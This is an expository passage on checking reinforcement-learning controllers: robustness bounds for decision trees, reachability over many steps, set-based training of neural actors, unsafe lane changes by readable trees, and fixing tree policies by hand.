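The method comes from *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which applies it to trees with fixed outputs. Its running time is O(nd), proportional to the number of nodes n times the number of inputs d. The eight-leaf lander tree has 15 nodes, counting tests and leaves, and eight inputs, so there are only 120 intervals. For common kinds of neural network, answering such questions exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The same is true of large groups of trees that decide together, so this advantage comes from using a single tree.

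### How large an error the controller can tolerate

Boxes can also show how wrong the sensors could be before the controller does something unacceptable. Suppose the car is 14 metres behind another and closing at 3 metres per second. The box for one leaf with a dangerous action covers gaps below 10 metres and closing speeds above 5 metres per second. To land in that box, the gap reading must be wrong by 4 metres and the speed reading by 2 metres per second. If every reading can be off by up to r, in its own units, r has to reach 4, the larger of the two errors.

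Chen and colleagues therefore take the largest coordinate distance to each unacceptable leaf, then the smallest of these results over all such leaves:

r* = min over unacceptable leaves (max over inputs of the distance to the leaf's interval).

Paleja and colleagues use this method, but their printed formula takes the smallest distance over the inputs as well. In the example, the formula gives 2, but an error of 2 can lower the gap reading only to 12, which is still outside the box.

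The mistake has a larger effect when the tree has many inputs. An input that a path never tests can take any value, so its distance to the leaf's interval is always 0. A path with three tests in the lander tree leaves at least five of the eight inputs untested, so the printed formula gives 0 for its leaf whatever the state. Every controller with an unacceptable leaf would then look as if the slightest error could trigger that leaf. The formula errs on the side of caution, and correcting it doesn't change its O(nd) complexity.

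Even the correct formula compares metres with metres per second. An engineer needs to scale the inputs first, so that an error of a given size is about equally plausible in each.

### From one action to a whole journey

Bounding each action doesn't show that the controller is safe over time. Suppose the car is 5 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second. Even at the rule's hardest braking, 4 metres per second squared, it would close 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres before matching the other car's speed, so it crashes although every action is within the proven bounds.

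To rule out a crash, the engineer also needs a model of how the world responds. *VESPA* (2026) starts with a box of possible states and follows it step by step through the controller and its environment. The tree's tests cut the box into pieces with one action each. The method then works out where each piece goes, checks it against the safety requirement and cuts it again at the next step. The number of pieces can grow quickly. If every piece reached all eight leaves of a tree, ten steps would produce 8¹⁰ pieces, or more than a billion. *VESPA* also assumes that the environment has no randomness and that each leaf gives a single action, whereas an ICCT's linear leaves give a range of actions.

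*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes two ways to check a controller over T steps. The first is to write all the steps as one logical problem, but this requires T copies of the controller and can become too hard to solve. The second is to follow sets of states a few steps at a time. This is easier, but each approximation can add states that the controller never reaches, so a safe controller may fail the check.

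For some tasks, verification is easier with an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), which introduced VIPER, found such a set to verify a tree for a simplified version of Pong. For a pole on a cart, it had to rely on several approximations.

### Neural actors trained for verification

Engineers can verify some neural actors too, especially those trained for it. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) modified DDPG to train such actors in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their actor processes a set containing every state within a distance ε of the measured one, and the algorithm calculates a set guaranteed to contain all the resulting actions. The actor update follows the critic's slope at the centre of the action set, much as ordinary DDPG does, and adds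 a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the set's width.

In a linear controller a = kx + b, this penalty reduces the size of the weight k, which makes the controller less sensitive to errors in x but also gentler in its reactions. If x can be off by ε either way, the possible actions span 2|k|ε. The lander's braking rule has a weight of −2, so an error of up to 0.1 in either direction spreads its commands over a range of 0.4.

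Wendl and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum, a navigation task and two simulated drones. They could verify the resulting actors for input errors up to nine times as large as those that other training methods allowed. For the navigation task, they also tried four verification programs:

| Verification program | Ordinary DDPG actor | Set-based actor |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 seconds | 2 seconds |
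| CROWN-Reach | 130 seconds | 21 seconds |
| JuliaReach | could not verify | 4 seconds |
| NNV | could not verify | 1,903 seconds |

Actors trained against particular attacks resisted those attacks, but their guaranteed performance was no better than that of ordinary DDPG actors.

On one of the drone tasks, even the version of the method that needs less computation lengthened training by about 75%, and the resulting drone climbed more slowly to its goal. The main experiments used small actors, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the guarantees require a model of the system. Wendl and colleagues also trained an actor for Hopper, but could test it only with simulated attacks because current verification programs don't support the MuJoCo tasks.

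These results weaken the argument that safety-critical controllers must be readable because networks can't be verified. But verification only covers the properties that an engineer thinks to check. A person reading a tree might notice that it ignores the distance to the car behind, even if nobody had planned to check that.

### Readable trees that drive unsafely

A readable controller can still be dangerous. The four-leaf tree in the previous section made 30 unsafe lane changes on I-94. A change counted as unsafe if the car moved too close to another car ahead or behind, or tried to enter a lane that didn't exist. The reward function penalised such changes, but it also rewarded speed.

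The tree may use too few inputs to judge whether a lane is clear. The state has 19 values, 16 of which are the distances and speeds of the nearest cars ahead and behind in each of four lanes. Judging whether a lane is clear takes four of these values. On any path through this tree, steering depends on at most three values (two in the tests and one in the formula). The limit is four in the four-leaf tree with two values per formula, which made no unsafe lane changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because a two-leaf tree that could use only two values made just 14 unsafe changes. But an engineer could count the inputs before the car drove, and would then know to test lane changes thoroughly.

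Paleja and colleagues also tested their trees on a simulated stretch of the I-280 motorway in California, where lanes split, appear and end. To make the simulation run faster, they included only the cars near the controlled car rather than all 119,347. Trees with two or eight leaves and two values per formula earned significantly higher returns than all three networks.

The paper's conclusion that the trees can drive safely on both motorways is stronger than its evidence supports. On I-94, four of the five trees made unsafe lane changes. For I-280, the paper reports returns but no counts of unsafe events, and a tree can earn a high return while driving dangerously.

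### Editing a rule by hand

An engineer can correct a fault in a tree without retraining, for example by changing a threshold. Suppose the engineer raises the threshold in the earlier example from 10 metres to 20 to make the car more cautious. At a gap of 12 metres, the acceleration falls from 0.5 to −0.4, as intended. But at a gap of 19 metres, the braking formula gives 0.3 × 19 − 4 = 1.7, so the car now accelerates more than three times as hard as before. Training fitted that formula only to gaps below 10 metres. It gives more than the original 0.5 at gaps above 15 metres, so a threshold of 15 would have avoided the problem.

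Recalculating the boxes would catch this mistake in seconds. Other effects appear only when the car drives. A car that keeps a longer gap invites others to cut in, and the resulting states may have been rare in training. The engineer therefore has to retest the edited controller, including in situations the edit wasn't meant to affect. Even a plausible change can fail, as most of the mirrored rules Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried on HalfCheetah did.

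People have fixed faults in tree policies by editing them by hand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes two such fixes in Atari games, where the trees choose from a fixed list of actions. In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game rewards it for destroying enemies and not for collecting each diver. The researchers added one line at the start of the program that sends the submarine up when a diver's position meets a set condition. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. Because the line comes first, it also overrides any later rule for dodging enemies, so a retest should measure survival as well as rescues.

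In Pong, one of the tree's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The two heights are almost perfectly correlated in normal play, so the fault didn't show in the score. But it lowered performance in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. After the researchers replaced the paddle's height with the ball's, the tree played as well as before in the normal game and avoided the drop in the modified one.

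It is less certain that people without such expertise can make useful edits. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) had 50 people, in five groups of ten, play a cooking game with an AI teammate. Four groups started with teammates controlled by trees, which the researchers had trained with PPO and pruned to two or three leaves. People who could see their teammate's tree scored no better than people who played with the same tree without seeing it.

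Another group could edit the tree between rounds. In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, this group scored higher than the one that could only look at the tree, and it improved over four rounds. People familiar with decision trees improved more. In a kitchen where the players had to cooperate, editing brought no significant improvement. The editing group's scores fell after the first round and recovered only later, so some early edits may have made the teammate worse. People with a neural teammate outscored all four tree groups in this kitchen, but the neural teammate had also scored higher than the trees in simulation, so it had an advantage from the start.
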